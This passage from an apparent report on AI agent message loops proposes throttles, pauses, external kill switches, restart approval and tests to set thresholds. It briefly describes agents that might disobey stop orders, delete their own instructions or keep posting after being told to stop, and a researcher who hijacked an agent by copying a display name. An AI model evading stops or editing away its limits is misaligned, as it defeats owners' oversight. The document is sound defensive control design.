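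Throttling an agent gives its operator more time to notice a loop. If Boyd's agent had been able to send only four messages an hour, 500 would have taken more than five days, and he would surely have noticed before the end. But the loop continues at the lower rate, and people still receive messages they don't want. Storing the excess messages to send later also creates a backlog, so the software should discard them or keep them as drafts for someone to check.

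A pause seems the best response to most triggers. During a pause, the agent can still read and write drafts, but it can't send anything or change anything that other people use. Where possible, the pause should cover only the affected conversation or item, so that a label being repeatedly added and removed on one report doesn't stop the agent from sorting the others. If five reports go wrong on the same day, as happened in Gemini CLI's repository, the fault is probably general and the whole agent should pause.

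A halt is equivalent to a trading firm's kill function. It ends everything the agent is running, including background programs, and revokes the agent's access to accounts. An owner might reserve it for an agent that has taken a severe action, tried to get around a pause, or kept sending through a route the pause didn't cover.

The mechanism that stops an agent has to be outside the model. A model that has misjudged when its work is finished may well misjudge whether to obey an instruction to stop, and an agent like Ash, which can edit its own instructions, can also delete that one. In the Slack loop the model never ran, so it couldn't have stopped the loop. The mechanism should also be outside the computer that the agent controls, for example in the service that holds its passwords. Once Discord no longer accepts an access key, a background program can't post with it, even if the program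 keeps running after being told to stop.

### Who hears the alarm and who may restart the agent

When its guard ends a turn, OpenClaw displays a notice inviting the reader to send a new message to continue. This works well for a person at a keyboard, but in a group chat another agent could answer the notice and restart the run without detecting a problem. An agent in a public channel should restart only after a named person approves it through a separate control that neither the agent nor other members of the channel can use. The control should check that person's account rather than their display name, because a researcher gained control of the agent Ash by copying a display name.

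Whoever restarts the agent needs to see which trigger fired, the agent's last actions before it and the messages still waiting. If the cause remains unclear, the agent can resume with permission only to write drafts. The counts should carry over after a restart. Otherwise an agent that stopped at 30 messages could send another 30 each time, and ten quick approvals would allow 300 more. Lifting a throttle automatically is acceptable because a mistake there does little harm, but automatically restarting a paused agent would let the loop resume after every pause.

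Alerts help only if someone receives them and acts on them. Knight Capital's staff didn't act on 97 emails, and Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings at once. Suppose a company runs 50 agents with eight triggers each, and every trigger raises one false alarm a month. The staff would get 400 false alarms a month, or about 13 a day, and would soon stop expecting a real one. The software should also combine all alarms from one incident into a single alert, since an incident like the label fight could otherwise produce thousands of them.

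A slowed agent should pause if its owner doesn't confirm an alert within, say, 15 minutes. At night this will sometimes stop a healthy agent until morning, but that is usually better than letting a faulty one write to strangers for eight hours. Alerts should go to the owner's phone or to a colleague on duty, never to the channel where the agents are talking.

People other than the agent's owner are often the first to notice a public loop. A link in the agent's profile could let them pause its replies in that conversation. Someone could misuse the link to silence an agent they dislike, but the owner can quickly undo the pause. Stopping the agent entirely should require more than one stranger's complaint.

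### Polling, retries and other useful repetition

Developers have good reason to object to strict limits, because much useful work is repetitive. An agent may have to check every minute whether a long calculation has finished, or retry a website after a brief fault. If a detector stops it at the third attempt, its owner has to take over the task and may switch the detector off. OpenClaw's old instructions for false alarms were to raise the thresholds or disable the detector that caused them.

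Users of the code editor Cursor have reported false alarms from its loop detection. In the forum thread *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes only when connected to Gemini models*, someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff acknowledges that loop detection can go off wrongly during long tasks with many changes. In *How to disable loop detection?*, a user reported that Cursor had stopped an agent for looping while it was playing a game from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for testing AI. A player may need to make the same move many times in such a game. These individual reports don't show how often false alarms happen, but they do show why a user might want the option to turn loop detection off.

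Setting separate limits for reading and sending removes most of the conflict. An owner can let an agent check a file 60 times in an hour, since this disturbs nobody, and still be strict about messages, because 60 identical posts in an hour are hardly ever useful. Comparing successive results also helps, since progress from 40% to 45% is a good reason to keep waiting.

Polling needs a deadline instead of a small limit on attempts. If a calculation normally takes an hour, the agent could check it every minute for three hours and then ask its owner what to do. OpenClaw's guard sets no deadline for the polling tools it exempts, and anyone who writes an extension can mark its tool as allowed to repeat. Under such an exemption, an agent could keep a loop going by polling forever for another agent's next message. Retries can also be limited, with a few attempts for a temporary fault and none for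 an expired login.

A 30-message limit will still stop some useful tasks. Two agents negotiating a complicated contract could need more than 30 messages, and the owner would have to read the conversation and approve 30 more. This takes time, but it also lets the owner see whether the agents are any closer to an agreement.

### How to find better thresholds

An experiment could replace the guesses in the table. Researchers would first run the triggers on agents in ordinary use, recording every alarm without slowing or stopping the agents. The agents' owners would then judge which alarms were real, ideally without knowing which trigger had raised them. If ten agents ran for 30 days each and a trigger raised no false alarms, its false-alarm rate would probably be below one per 100 agent-days. This assumes that the days are independent, so the agents should have different owners and tasks.

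Real loops may be too rare to test what share of them a trigger catches, so researchers would have to create some on a private server where no outsider could receive the messages. They could build echoes, endless retries, conversations between agents and conflicts over one resource, at speeds from one message a second to one every half hour. Some conversations should include a person who writes now and then, to measure how often those messages hide a loop from the trigger or cause a false alarm. A trigger that caught 30 out of 30 varied loops would probably catch at least 90% of loops of the same kinds.

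The researchers who set the thresholds shouldn't design all the test loops. A separate team could build half of them and keep them secret until the thresholds are final. This would show whether the triggers catch anything beyond the known cases. When a trigger goes off, the software could randomly warn the model or pause it. Comparing the two groups would show how many unwanted messages a pause prevents and how many useful tasks it delays.

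An owner can then choose a threshold by comparing the unwanted messages it prevents with the useful conversations it interrupts. Suppose 1,000 conversations include two endless loops, and a limit of 30 automatic messages per conversation interrupts 15 useful conversations while a limit of 100 interrupts one. The lower limit prevents 140 more unwanted messages but interrupts 14 more useful conversations, or ten messages prevented for each extra interruption. An owner whose agent texts strangers would probably accept that, but one whose agents talk only to each other in a private test channel would not.
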